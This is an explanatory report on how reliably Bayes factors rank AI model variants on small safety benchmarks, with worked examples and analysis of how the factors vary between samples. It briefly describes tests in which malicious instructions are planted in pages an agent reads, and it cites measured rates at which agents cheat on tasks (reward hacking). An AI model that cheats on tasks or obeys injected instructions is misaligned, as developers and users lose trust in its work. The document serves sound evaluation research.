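# Bayes factors on small safety benchmarks: how reliably they rank AI model variants

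## What does a Bayes factor compare when two AI model variants take the same safety test?

A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted a set of data than another did. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, developed the idea in the 1930s to weigh scientific theories against each other. AI developers can use it when system A fails a safety test slightly less often than system B, to compare the hypothesis that A is safer with the hypothesis that A was lucky in the cases the test contained.

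### Safety tests and their size

A safety evaluation puts an AI system in situations where it could do harm and scores what it does. Many newer evaluations test agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 such tests from 2023 to 2026. Agents need their own tests because a filter can block harmful text before anyone reads it, but an action such as sending an email may be impossible to undo. In some of these tests, a user directly asks the agent for something harmful. In others, the user's request is innocent, but the designers have planted malicious instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads during the task (indirect prompt injection). Others give the agent an ordinary goal and a rule that gets in the way,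 then record whether the agent breaks the rule.

In this report, an item is one prompt, task or scenario in a safety evaluation. A run is one attempt at an item. Runs of the same item can end differently because an AI system's output is partly random. A variant is any AI system under comparison, whether a checkpoint saved partway through training, a fine-tune (a copy with some extra training) or a released product. A ranking of variants is within noise if a new sample of items and runs of the same size would often reverse it or fail to support it.

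Most safety suites for agents are small by the standards of survey research or medicine. The audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reran several of the best-known ones, including AgentHarm, a test of willingness to carry out harmful tasks, with 44 base behaviours; the workplace-chat part of AgentDojo, with 100 items; and a sample of 300 items from InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection. These suites are small largely because they take so much work to build. For *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, people had to check by hand that each environment worked, that the agent had a fair chance of running into the risk, and that there was a clear rule for deciding whether the harm had occurred. This took two months and produced 492 examples. Questions for a chatbot take much less work to make, and the automated pipeline in *SafetyFlow* (2025) yields a suite of about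 22,500. *SafetyFlow* settled on that size after finding that smaller samples exaggerated the differences between systems and gave unstable results.

A current example is the reward-hacking test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security startup. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. The uncertainty is large compared with some of these gaps. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Astra ranks ahead of Sol by 0.3 percentage points, and the scores alone don't show whether that order is meaningful.

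### Two meanings of "model"

AI researchers use "model" for the system under test, while statisticians use it for a mathematical description of how data arise. In statistics, "model selection" means choosing between such descriptions. A Bayes factor compares models only in the statistical sense. Here, "variant" means the AI system, and "hypothesis" means the statistical description of the scores.

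A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses, each of which describes both variants at once. One might be "A and B have equal failure rates" and the other "A and B have failure rates that differ, probably by a few percentage points". A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a difference means that the observed scores are ten times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. It doesn't mean that A is ten times as safe as B, or even that A is the safer of the two.

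### Evidence, priors and odds

A hypothesis with no unknown parameters gives the data a definite probability, and the Bayes factor for two such hypotheses is the ratio of those probabilities. Colling and Szűcs (2018), in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis*, use the example of a coin that lands heads twice in ten flips. That result is about 30 times as probable if the coin is fair as it is if the coin has a 70% chance of heads, so the Bayes factor is about 30 in favor of the fair coin.

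Usually at least one hypothesis does have a loose end. "The coin is biased" leaves open how biased, and "the variants differ" leaves open by how much. To get a probability for the data, the analyst must add a prior, which is a distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity, chosen before looking at the data. The probability of the data, averaged over the prior, is the evidence for the hypothesis (statisticians also call it the marginal likelihood):

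evidence for H = ∫ p(data | θ, H) · p(θ | H) dθ

Here θ is the unknown quantity, such as the coin's chance of heads. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two evidences. BF10 divides the evidence for H1, the hypothesis of a difference, by the evidence for H0, the hypothesis of no difference, so values above 1 favour a difference. BF01 is its reciprocal.

The Bayes factor depends on what the analyst means by "biased". If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely for a biased coin, two heads in ten flips favour bias by about 2 to 1. If biased coins instead lean heavily towards heads, the same ten flips favour a fair coin by nearly 9 to 1. Colling and Szűcs rightly see no contradiction, because the two calculations compare different pairs of hypotheses. But reporting either number as the evidence for "an effect" in general is misleading.

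Beliefs about the hypotheses themselves come in separately. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, the standard review of the subject, give the rule in one line:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are how probable H1 was relative to H0 before the data, and the posterior odds are how probable it is relative to H0 after. If a developer changes only the way a variant formats its answers, and puts the odds at 10 to 1 against this having changed its safety, a Bayes factor of 4 in favor of a difference leaves the odds at 2.5 to 1 against. The prior odds are separate from the prior over the size of the difference, which is used to calculate the Bayes factor, so two people who disagree about the prior odds can still agree on the Bayes factor.

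Using a Bayes factor doesn't require believing that either hypothesis is exactly true. Kass and Raftery point out that the log of the evidence for a hypothesis is a sum of prediction scores, where each score is the log probability the hypothesis assigns to a data point, given the earlier ones. The log Bayes factor is the difference between the two hypotheses' totals. *Mesoscopic Bayesian Inference by Solvable Models* (Katakami, Kashiwamura and colleagues, 2024) uses the physics term "Bayesian free energy" for minus the log evidence, so a difference in free energies is a log Bayes factor, up to sign.

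Researchers mostly use two verbal scales to judge whether a Bayes factor is large. The version of Jeffreys's scale below combines two of his grades, as Kass and Raftery do.

| Label on Jeffreys's scale | BF10 | Label on the scale of Kass and Raftery | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3 |
| Substantial | 3.2 to 10 | Positive | 3 to 20 |
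| Strong | 10 to 100 | Strong | 20 to 150 |
| Decisive | over 100 | Very strong | over 150 |

The boundaries between these labels are conventions and don't follow from probability theory. A Bayes factor of 15 is "strong" on Jeffreys's scale but "positive" on Raftery's. Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* lists a later version that calls values from 1 to 3 "anecdotal" and values from 3 to 10 "moderate". Raftery (1996) gave a practical reason for coarser grades: when he varied the prior within reasonable limits, the result often crossed two of Jeffreys's boundaries but rarely more than one of his own. Kass and Raftery call the labels a rough description of scientific standards and "not a calibration". They cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should settle a criminal case only if the odds reach 1,000 to 1. No comparable standard exists for holding back an AI release, and labels borrowed from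 psychology can't serve as one.

### The paired comparison

Suppose that a grader gives each run a harm score from 0 to 10, and that variants A and B each attempt the same N items once. The simplest description of the scores is a sum of three parts, with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise:

score of A on item i = item effect aᵢ + variant effect v_A + noise

score of B on item i = item effect aᵢ + variant effect v_B + noise

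The item effect covers whatever makes a scenario tempting or harmless for both variants. Subtracting A's score from B's on every item removes it:

dᵢ = (v_B − v_A) + (difference of the two noises)

Here δ is v_B − v_A, so a positive δ means that B does more harm on average and A is safer. The differences dᵢ then follow a Gaussian distribution with mean δ and variance σ². This is a linear regression with only a constant term.

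Pairing helps because items in a safety suite can differ enormously in difficulty, and taking the difference dᵢ removes that variation. It doesn't remove interaction between item and variant, such as when a scenario is especially hard for B. Faulkenberry (2018), in *Computing Bayes factors to measure evidence from experiments*, simulates scores from a similar sum with an added term for interaction. With one run per item, the data can't separate this interaction from run-to-run noise, so σ has to cover both.

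The calculation also assumes that the items are independent draws from the kind of situation the developer cares about, that σ is known, and that the noise is Gaussian. Treating σ as known is nearly harmless with 100 items but less so with 20. Pass-or-fail scores can satisfy the Gaussian assumption only approximately.

Now set up the two hypotheses. Under H0, δ = 0. Under H1, δ is unknown and has the prior N(0, τ²). The prior width τ fixes how large a difference counts as likely under H1, and the prior is symmetric, so it favours neither variant. Two abbreviations keep the algebra short:

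r = N·τ²/σ²

z = √N · (mean of the dᵢ) / σ

The number z is the observed mean difference in units of its standard error, σ/√N.

Since σ is known, only the mean difference matters: everything else in the data is equally probable under both hypotheses and cancels from the ratio. Under H0 the mean difference has the distribution N(0, σ²/N). Under H1 it is the sum of a true difference with variance τ² and sampling noise with variance σ²/N, so its distribution is N(0, τ² + σ²/N), and that variance equals (σ²/N)(1 + r). Dividing the second Gaussian density by the first gives

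BF10 = (1 + r)^(−1/2) · exp[(z²/2) · (1 − 1/(1 + r))]

and, after taking logarithms,

**ln BF10 = −½ ln(1 + r) + (z²/2) · r/(1 + r)**

The first term is always negative. It penalizes H1 for spreading its probability over many possible differences, most of which did not occur. The second term grows with the square of the observed difference. The Bayes factor favors H1 only when the second term is larger in magnitude than the first.

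Jenkins and Peacock (2011), in *The power of Bayesian evidence in astronomy*, arrive at the same formula, with the noise set to one, for a telescope that records the positions of N photons. They wanted to know whether the source sits exactly at a position fixed in advance or somewhere near it. The mathematics is indifferent to whether the dᵢ are photon positions or harm scores. (They also warn that the result is a noisy statistic, which would change a good deal if the experiment were repeated.)

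Jeffreys's shortcut, BF01 ≈ 3p√n, provides a second check on the formula above. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) recommends it for p below 0.10, where p is the probability, if there were no difference, of data at least as extreme as those observed. The shortcut assumes a prior about as informative as one data point. With p = 0.05 and n = 100, it gives 1.5 to 1 in favour of no difference. The formula gives the same result with the matching values τ = σ (so r = 100) and z = 1.96: ln BF10 = −2.31 + 1.90 = −0.41, so BF01 = 1.5.

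Two more quantities describe the true values rather than the sample. The standardised difference is δ/σ, and the signal strength is λ = N(δ/σ)². When δ is positive, z varies around √λ with a standard deviation of 1, so λ determines how well data of size N can separate two variants.

### Whether they differ, and which is safer

Ranking A above B requires knowing whether the variants differ and, if they do, which one is safer. BF10 measures evidence only about whether they differ. It depends on z², so it is the same whether A or B scored better.

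For the direction, stay inside H1 and update the prior on δ. Combining two Gaussians gives another Gaussian, whose mean is the observed mean difference times r/(1 + r) and whose standard deviation is (σ/√N)·√(r/(1 + r)). Dividing the mean by the standard deviation yields

**P(δ > 0 | data, H1) = Φ( z · √(r/(1 + r)) )**

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This is the probability that A is safer, given that there is a difference. Written as odds, it gives the direction odds.

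Suppose a test has 100 items, with a standard deviation σ of 2 points and a prior width τ of 1 point, so τ/σ = 0.5. B scored 0.4 points worse than A on average. The standard error is 2/√100 = 0.2 points, so z = 0.4/0.2 = 2, and r = 100 × 0.5² = 25.

The log Bayes factor in favor of a difference is ln BF10 = −½ ln 26 + 2 × 25/26 = −1.629 + 1.923 = 0.294, so BF10 = 1.34. On either verbal scale, that is not worth more than a bare mention.

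Since √(25/26) = 0.981 and Φ(1.961) = 0.975, the odds that A is safer are 0.975 to 0.025, or about 39 to 1.

So one dataset gives 1.3 to 1 and 39 to 1. It is tempting to suspect a mistake, but both numbers are right, and splitting H1 into its two halves shows why. "A is safer" is the half with positive δ, and "B is safer" the half with negative δ. Each hypothesis gave some probability density to a mean difference of 0.4 points:

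| Hypothesis | Density at the observed 0.4 points |
|---|---|
| A is safer | 0.706 |
| No difference | 0.270 |
| B is safer | 0.018 |

The observed gap of two standard errors has a density of 0.706 if A is safer and 0.018 if B is safer, so the direction odds are 39 to 1 in favor of A. The hypothesis that the variants differ is an even mixture of these two possibilities, which gives it a density of 0.362. The density under no difference is 0.270, so the Bayes factor for a difference is only 1.34. The direction odds are much larger because the gap fits poorly with B being safer but reasonably well with no difference. Even "A is safer" on its own is favored over "no difference" by only 2.6 to 1.

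The contrast is no quirk of z = 2. With r still at 25, the formulas give:

| z | For or against a difference | Odds that A is safer, given a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 to 1 against | even |
| 1 | 3.2 to 1 against | 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 to 1 for | 39 to 1 |
| 3 | 15 to 1 for | about 610 to 1 |

At z = 1, the data are evidence against any difference between A and B, but if there is one, they favour A. A fresh sample of 100 items could easily change z by 1 in either direction, which would move the worked example to the row above or below.

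The same distinction applies to p-values. *Resurrecting the One-Sided P-value as a Likelihood Ratio* (2021) treats the two-sided p-value as a test of whether an effect exists, regardless of direction, and the one-sided p-value as a test of direction. Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, show that the one-sided p-value is equivalent to the posterior probability of the hypothesis under test, and Aust and colleagues trace this result, for a symmetric prior, back to Jeffreys. In the Gaussian formula, the two values converge as the prior widens. They are already close at r = 25, where z = 2 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.023 and a posterior probability of 0.025 that B is safer.

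A p-value does not convert as simply into odds that a difference exists. Faulkenberry reworks a published experiment in which 73 people took caffeine or a placebo before a memory test. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.049), yet his approximate Bayes factor is 1.16 in favour of no difference. Halving that p-value gives direction odds of about 40 to 1 for caffeine. Anyone who reads a p-value just under 0.05 as solid evidence that two variants differ is, in effect, treating the odds on the direction of a difference as the odds that there is one.

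### Which decisions need which odds

If "difference" and "no difference" are equally likely before the test, the posterior probabilities in the worked example are 56% that A is safer, 43% that there is no difference, and 1.4% that B is safer.

A developer who must ship either A or B, with equal cost and equal usefulness, can go by the direction of the difference. Shipping A is a mistake only if B is safer, and the chance of that is 1.4%. The 43% chance that the variants are equally safe doesn't affect the decision, because either choice would then be fine. A Bayes factor of only 1.3 would be an odd reason not to choose A here.

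However, a claim that a new round of safety training worked is false if nothing changed, and there is a 43% chance of that. The same problem applies to blocking a release because the variant seems to have got worse, or to adding a result to a scientific paper. These decisions depend on the odds of a difference, and 1.3 to 1 is too low to justify them.

Sometimes the developer hopes to show that there is no difference, for instance that a compressed, cheaper variant is as safe as the original. Kass and Raftery describe biologists in a similar position, whose theory implied equal proportions of a certain mutation in two lines of bacteria. The proportions came out nearly equal, and a standard significance test did not reject equality. A Bayes factor can measure how strongly the data support equality, which such a test can't do. But if the two variants tie exactly, z = 0 and the formula reduces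 to its maximum, BF01 = √(1 + r), so 100 items with τ/σ = 0.5 can favour "no difference" by at most 5.1 to 1.

When a safer variant is worse in other ways, neither kind of odds is enough to decide whether to use it. Suppose A is slower than B and worth using only if it is safer by at least 0.3 points. If there is a difference, the posterior for δ has mean 0.385 and standard deviation 0.196, so the probability that δ exceeds 0.3 is Φ(0.43), or 67%. Multiplying by the 57% probability that there is a difference gives 38%. A is therefore probably not worth using, even though the odds on direction favor it by 39 to 1.

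H0, the hypothesis that δ = 0, can stand in for "a difference too small to matter", as long as such a difference is well below the standard error, here 0.2 points. This makes H0 useful even though it is probably never exactly true, since any extra training alters a variant's behaviour somewhere and a long enough test would show some difference. For example, a fine-tune for a new writing style may well shift the average harm score by a hundredth of a point. Someone who drops H0 and asks only about the direction and size of the difference has to count that fine-tune as safer or less safe than its parent, and will always have an order to report, even when the test provides little evidence for it.

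## How much does a Bayes factor change from one small sample to the next?

In the worked example, one sample of 100 items gave a Bayes factor of 1.34 in favour of a difference. Testing the same two variants on another 100 items of the same kind would have produced a different gap and a different Bayes factor. In the Gaussian case, a little algebra shows how much the Bayes factor would change.

### The distribution of the log Bayes factor

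Suppose that someone repeats the test many times, with N fresh items each time. The variants don't change, so the true difference δ stays fixed and only the sampling noise varies. Take δ to be positive, so that A really is the safer one. Then

z = √λ + ε

where λ = N(δ/σ)² is the signal strength and ε is a standard Gaussian variable that takes a new value in each sample. The Bayes factor depends on the square:

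z² = λ + 2√λ·ε + ε²

Statisticians call this a non-central chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom and non-centrality λ. Its mean is 1 + λ. Its variance is 2 + 4λ, of which ε² contributes 2 and 2√λ·ε contributes 4λ. (The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add.)

In the formula for ln BF10, only z² changes from sample to sample, and its coefficient is ½·r/(1+r). It follows that

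mean of ln BF10 = −½ ln(1 + r) + ½(1 + λ) · r/(1 + r)

**variance of ln BF10 = (r/(1 + r))² · (1 + 2λ)/2**

With 100 items and τ/σ = 0.5, as before, r is 25, and the formulas give:

| True δ/σ | λ | Mean of ln BF10 | Standard deviation of ln BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.15 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.67 | 1.18 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.77 | 2.04 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 3.18 | 2.96 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 6.54 | 3.91 |

The log Bayes factor gets noisier as the true difference grows because it depends on z², and a change of 1 in z changes z² much more when z is around 4 than when it is around 0. But the mean grows faster than the standard deviation. For large λ the mean is about λ/2 and the standard deviation about √λ, so doubling a large difference roughly quadruples the mean and only doubles the standard deviation. The noise is a problem in the middle of the table, where the standard deviation is larger than the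 mean. At δ/σ = 0.2, a shift of one standard deviation changes the Bayes factor by a factor of nearly 8.

In *The distribution of Bayes' factor*, Amendola, Patel and colleagues (2024) derive the general version for cosmology, which covers any two linear hypotheses with Gaussian noise where the simpler one is the other with some parameters fixed. If the hypotheses differ by one parameter, the log Bayes factor is a shifted and rescaled non-central chi-squared variable, whatever the width of the prior. If they differ by more, it is in general a weighted sum of several such variables. Their expressions for the mean and variance reduce to the two above when the only extra parameter is δ. *Exploring the interplay of late-time dynamical dark energy and new physics* (2026) derives an analytical distribution of this kind because simulating enough mock datasets to estimate its tails accurately would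 take too much computation.

### The same 100-item test, repeated

Now suppose the true gap between A and B is 0.4 points and the standard deviation σ is still 2 points. Then δ/σ = 0.2 and λ = 4, so z varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. In about 68% of samples, z falls between 1 and 3, and the Bayes factors at those two values are 0.32 and 15. Two teams could therefore report odds of 3 to 1 against any difference and 15 to 1 in favour of one, without either having drawn an especially unusual sample.

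The next table covers the same range of true differences.

| True δ/σ | Middle 68% of BF10 | BF10 above 3 | BF10 below 1/3 | B scores better than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 to 0.51 | 2% | 71% | (no true order) |
| 0.1 | 0.21 to 1.3 | 8% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 to 15 | 35% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 to 420 | 73% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 15 to 32,000 | 95% | 0.2% | 0.003% |

Solving the ln BF10 formula for z confirms the entries for δ/σ = 0.2. BF10 exceeds 3 when z² is above (ln 3 + ½ ln 26) · 2 · 26/25 = 5.67, so z must be more than 2.38 from zero. With z centred on 2, this happens in 35% of samples. BF10 falls below 1/3 when z is within 1.05 of zero, which happens in 17% of samples. The remaining 48% give a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3, which is weak evidence either way.

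If two teams each draw their own 100 items to test a gap of this size, the chance that both find clear evidence of a difference (a Bayes factor above 3) is 0.35², or about 12%. The chance that they contradict each other, with one Bayes factor above 3 and the other below 1/3, is 2 × 0.35 × 0.17, which is also about 12%.

The order of the scores is much steadier than the Bayes factor. B scores higher only when z is negative, which has a probability of Φ(−2), or 2%. Even then, the Bayes factor rarely favours a difference, because z would have to fall below −1.84, nearly four standard deviations from its centre. That happens about once in 16,000 samples. So a small test may well fail to show that a difference exists, but it will hardly ever give good evidence for a difference in the wrong direction.

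That comfort shrinks as the gap does. With a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the wrong variant comes out ahead in 16% of samples, and half of all samples count by more than 3 to 1 against a difference that does exist. (H1 expected differences of around half a standard deviation, so a much smaller one looks more like nothing.)

The average Bayes factor over repeated samples is a poor summary of a typical result here. In this model the average equals exp(rλ/2). For λ = 4 that is e⁵⁰, a 22-digit number, while the median is only 1.34. A few rare samples with very large z account for nearly all of the average, so quantiles or the logarithm of the Bayes factor are more useful when simulating this test.

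These figures assume that the scores are Gaussian. Bayes factors can vary much more when neither hypothesis describes the data well.

### A straight line with and without an intercept

Katakami and colleagues studied the same problem as it arises when physicists calibrate an instrument. They compared two hypotheses about N measurements, a line through the origin (y = ax) and a line with a free intercept (y = ax + b). They assumed Gaussian measurement noise with known variance and flat priors on a and b over a fixed range. They centred the x values on zero, which makes the estimates of slope and intercept independent.

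Each hypothesis has a free energy (minus its log evidence) that depends on the noise in all N measurements. The useful result is that nearly all of this noise cancels when one free energy is subtracted from the other. Both hypotheses fit the slope equally well, and both have to live with the same scatter around the line. Only the estimated intercept remains, and it equals the true b plus σ/√N times a single standard Gaussian variable. For large N, the difference in free energies is

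ΔF = z²/2 − ln(prior range of b) + ½ ln(2πσ²/N)

where z is the estimated intercept in units of its standard error. ΔF is the log Bayes factor in favour of the intercept. Apart from the flat prior, this is the formula for two variants with b in place of δ: a term that grows with z², minus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of N.

The authors drew 100,000 samples of each size (N = 5, 100 and 1,000) from this distribution, with a noise variance of 1. When the true intercept was 1, the Bayes factor often favored the wrong line at N = 5 but almost never did at N = 100. When the true intercept was 0, errors became rarer as N grew, but some remained at N = 1,000.

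They don't state the range of their flat prior, so their exact error rates can't be recomputed, but the Gaussian formula reproduces the pattern. With a prior width τ equal to the noise standard deviation, r equals N, and the Bayes factor favours the intercept when z² exceeds ln(1 + N) · (1 + N)/N. The chances of a wrong choice are then:

| N | True intercept of 1 | True intercept of 0 |
|---|---|---|
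| 5 | 22% | 14% |
| 100 | less than one in a trillion | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | smaller still | 0.9% |

The two columns differ so much because evidence for the correct line grows much faster with N when the intercept is 1 than when it is 0. If the intercept is 1, λ equals N, so going from 100 to 1,000 measurements raises the average log Bayes factor by about 450. If the intercept is 0, z² varies around 1 however many measurements there are, and an error occurs whenever it exceeds the penalty. The penalty rises only as ½ ln N, so the same tenfold increase in data adds 1.15 to the log Bayes factor for the simpler line, which multiplies the Bayes factor by about 3.

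This asymmetry is general. *Bayesian variable and hazard structure selection in the General Hazard model* (2026) derives both rates for survival-time data. The Bayes factor for a hypothesis relative to the true one shrinks exponentially with sample size if the hypothesis lacks a needed parameter, but only as a power of the sample size if it has a needless one, roughly 1/√n for each extra parameter. *Bayesian Variable Selection with the Quasi-Posterior* (2026) obtains the exponential rate for a substitute Bayes factor that doesn't require a full probability model of the data, and cites Dawid (2011) for the standard case.

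A developer who wants to show that a cheaper variant is as safe as the original needs evidence for no difference, which is the side of this asymmetry that grows slowly. With τ/σ still at 0.5, an exact tie on 100 items gives odds of 5.1 to 1 for no difference, and an exact tie on 1,000 items gives only about 16 to 1 (√251).

Katakami and colleagues assumed in their main analysis that the noise level is known, which it never is in a safety test. In an appendix, they instead estimated the noise variance for each simulated dataset, separately under each hypothesis, by choosing the value with the lowest free energy, and then recomputed ΔF. The results with estimated and known noise differed at N = 5 and converged as N grew. The overall map of where selection succeeds and fails looked the same.

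A rough calculation for the 100-item test leads to the same conclusion. An estimate of σ from 100 differences has a relative error of about 1/√198, or 7%, which makes z² wrong by about 14%. At z = 2, that shifts the log Bayes factor by about 0.27 in a typical sample. The change from one sample of items to the next is 2.04, more than seven times as large. With only five items, the estimate of σ would typically be off by about 35%, which is too much to treat it as known.

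### Are 100 data points enough?

The same paper concludes that model selection is stable at about 100 data points, and suggests that the theory can guide the design of real measurements. That threshold depends on the size of the effect, so it doesn't show that a 100-item safety benchmark is large enough for stable model selection.

In the simulations, the true intercept was 1 and so was the standard deviation of the noise. In the language of this comparison, δ/σ = 1, and 100 data points give a signal strength of 100. Safety differences are rarely that large. Suppose that A fails 10% of items and B fails 15%, and that the outcomes of the two variants on an item are independent. Score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. Then

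δ = 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05

σ² = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2175, so σ = 0.466

δ/σ = 0.107

With 100 items, the signal strength is 100 × 0.107², or about 1.15. To reach a signal strength of 100, the developer would need 100/0.0115, or about 8,700 items. The guideline does fit a comparison between a variant that fails 10% of items and one that fails 66%, since δ/σ is then very close to 1, but the ranking of those two is obvious without a Bayes factor.

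This comparison would need 8,700 pass-or-fail items to be as easy as the one in the simulation, or fewer if the variants tend to fail on the same items, which makes σ smaller. A useful comparison requires a signal strength well below 100, so it also needs fewer items. The row for δ/σ = 0.1 in the table above is a fair guide to the results with 100 items and failure rates of 10% and 15%. In that row, the Bayes factor is above 3 in about one sample in twelve, and the wrong variant is ahead in about one in six or seven.

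In Katakami and colleagues' results, the number of data points, N, did not by itself determine whether model selection succeeded. When they varied both N and the noise variance, selection tended to fail where the two were similar, which for an intercept of 1 means a signal strength near 1. The region of failure was wider with an intercept of 0.5.

Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2022), in *Intrinsic regularization effect in Bayesian nonlinear regression scaled by observed data*, reached a similar conclusion for nonlinear regression. They define the "fineness" of a dataset as the number of observations divided by the noise variance. Their main example used Bayesian analysis to choose between no peak, one peak and two peaks in a noisy signal. When the signal had two strongly overlapping peaks, the analysis selected a simpler model at low fineness and the two-peak model only above a critical value.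 The signal strength λ is this fineness multiplied by δ². Quadrupling the number of items therefore raises λ as much as halving the standard deviation of the noise, and halving the true difference between the variants cancels either gain.

### What happens when a threshold decides

A developer may want a fixed rule, such as accepting that two variants differ only when the Bayes factor exceeds a set threshold. Jenkins and Peacock calculated how often such rules succeed, using the common "decisive" threshold of 5 on the natural log scale, which is odds of 148 to 1.

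In their example, which has the same formula as the paired comparison, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and σ stands for the prior width. Their Nσ² is therefore r in the notation used here, and they set it to 8. The calculation takes three steps:

1. For ln BF10 to reach 5, z² must reach 2 · (9/8) · (5 + ½ ln 9) = 13.7, so z must be at least 3.70 from zero.
2. If there is no difference, z is a standard Gaussian variable and goes that far with probability 0.0002. This is the false-positive rate.
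3. If there is a difference, and its size varies as the prior says, z has a standard deviation of √(1 + r) = 3. It then goes that far with probability 0.22. This is the power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists.

The paper reports a power of 0.19, but its formula gives 0.217. With either value, the rule misses a real difference about four times in five, and it raises a false alarm once in about 5,000 tests. Jenkins and Peacock call this excessively conservative. They attribute it to the threshold, which they consider too strict because the log evidence ratio is so noisy with this little data.

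Their third step involves choosing between measuring the same galaxy repeatedly and measuring a different galaxy each time. In the first case only the measurement noise varies, while in the second the true value varies too. This choice also matters for safety tests of AI variants. The first case corresponds to testing the same two variants on a fresh set of items each time. The second corresponds to a developer testing a different pair of variants each time, so the true difference also varies.

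Power averaged over the prior can differ greatly from power at a fixed difference. In the 100-item test with r = 25, the threshold of 148 to 1 has a false-positive rate of 0.02%. Its power is 47% when averaged over differences drawn from the prior, but 4% for a fixed difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.4 points. The average is this high only because the prior includes many large differences, which are easy to detect. A release gate that blocked a new variant only at 148 to 1 would let through 96% of variants that had got worse by 0.4 points.

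Lowering the threshold increases both power and false alarms. At a Bayes factor of 3, the same test detects the 0.4-point difference in 35% of samples and raises a false alarm in 1.7%. *Using evidence to make decisions* (Jenkins, 2014) shows how to calculate the probability that an alarm is correct from such figures. It is the power times the prior odds, divided by that same product plus the false-alarm rate. This probability is 95% at even prior odds, but 67% if only one comparison in eleven involves a real difference (prior odds of 1 to 10). Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed difference, and the balance for a safety test may be the reverse of that in astronomy.

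Jenkins simulated a single, rather noisy line in a spectrum and tested whether its shape was Gaussian or Lorentzian (a similar curve with heavier tails). The two fitted curves were hard to tell apart by eye, yet the Bayes factor was 335 to 1 in favour of the Lorentzian. When he repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the Bayes factors fell into every category of Jeffreys's scale, from "not worth more than a bare mention" to "decisive". The average log Bayes factor corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1.

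He also recalls that Alan Turing knew of this scatter from his codebreaking work in the Second World War. Turing assumed that the log Bayes factor in favour of the true hypothesis has a Gaussian distribution, and found that its variance must then be twice its mean. Jenkins could not find Turing's proof, but a short one exists. Let W be the log Bayes factor, with mean m and variance s². Over samples generated by the true hypothesis, the average of 1/BF is 1, because the averaging adds up the probabilities that the false hypothesis gives to all possible data. For a Gaussian W, the average of e^(−W) is exp(−m + s²/2). Setting this equal to 1 gives s² = 2m.

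The rule fits Jenkins's simulation well. Odds of 33 to 1 correspond to a log Bayes factor of 3.5, so the standard deviation should be √7, or 2.6. About 34% of samples should exceed 100 to 1, and Jenkins reports a power just under 40% at that threshold. The formula for two variants also approaches Turing's ratio when λ is large, since its mean tends to λ/2 and its variance to λ. For small differences, the variance is larger relative to the mean. At λ = 4, it is more than five times the mean, because the penalty for a vague prior lowers the mean but barely changes the variance.

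Jenkins and Peacock say there is arguably no point in computing an evidence ratio to better than a factor of 2. By the same reasoning, a safety report that gives a Bayes factor as 1.34 includes more digits than the data support, because a second set of items would probably change the first digit.

### Does the spread matter once the data are in?

Many Bayesians would object to asking how much a Bayes factor changes between samples. It measures the relative support that the developer's actual results give the two hypotheses, so samples that nobody drew have no bearing on it. A stronger form of the objection is that the Bayes factor already allows for sampling noise, because the probabilities under each hypothesis include it. Someone who obtains 15 to 1 and then lowers it to, say, 5 to 1 because "Bayes factors are noisy" has counted the same noise twice.

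This is right, and Jenkins and Peacock accept that, once the data are in hand, the evidence ratio expresses what is known about the relative odds. But they reply that an astronomer deciding whether to build an observatory also needs to know how often the chosen rule leads to a wrong decision, and the Bayes factor from one dataset doesn't contain that information. Their reply applies even more strongly to AI developers, who may compare checkpoints every week and apply the same rule each time.

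Suppose that a developer makes 100 such comparisons with 100 items each. In half of them the variants are equally safe, and in the other half they differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The rule is to report a difference when BF10 exceeds 3, report no difference when it is below 1/3, and otherwise report nothing. On average:

| Report | Number | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 18 | 1 |
| No difference | 44 | 8 or 9 |
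| Nothing | 38 | – |

The odds are accurate in this test, provided the prior roughly suits the differences that occur. A Bayes factor below 1/3 here means odds of between 3 and 5.1 to 1 in favour of no difference, so about one such report in five should be wrong, and about one in five is. The developer could not have learned from any single Bayes factor that the rule would find only 18 of the 50 real differences, but could have calculated this from the sampling distribution before running a test.

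A developer who already has a result can estimate how much the Bayes factor might vary across repetitions of the study, using a method proposed in *Stochastic Bayes factors* (Egidi and Ntzoufras, 2026). The paper adopts the phrase "dance of Bayes factors" for this variation. For each hypothesis, the method draws parameter values that are plausible given the observed data, simulates new datasets of the same size from them, and computes the Bayes factor of each dataset. A hypothesis is "compatible" if the observed Bayes factor is unsurprising among its simulated ones, and "dominant" if nearly all of its simulated Bayes factors favour it. A hypothesis that meets both criteria has strong support.

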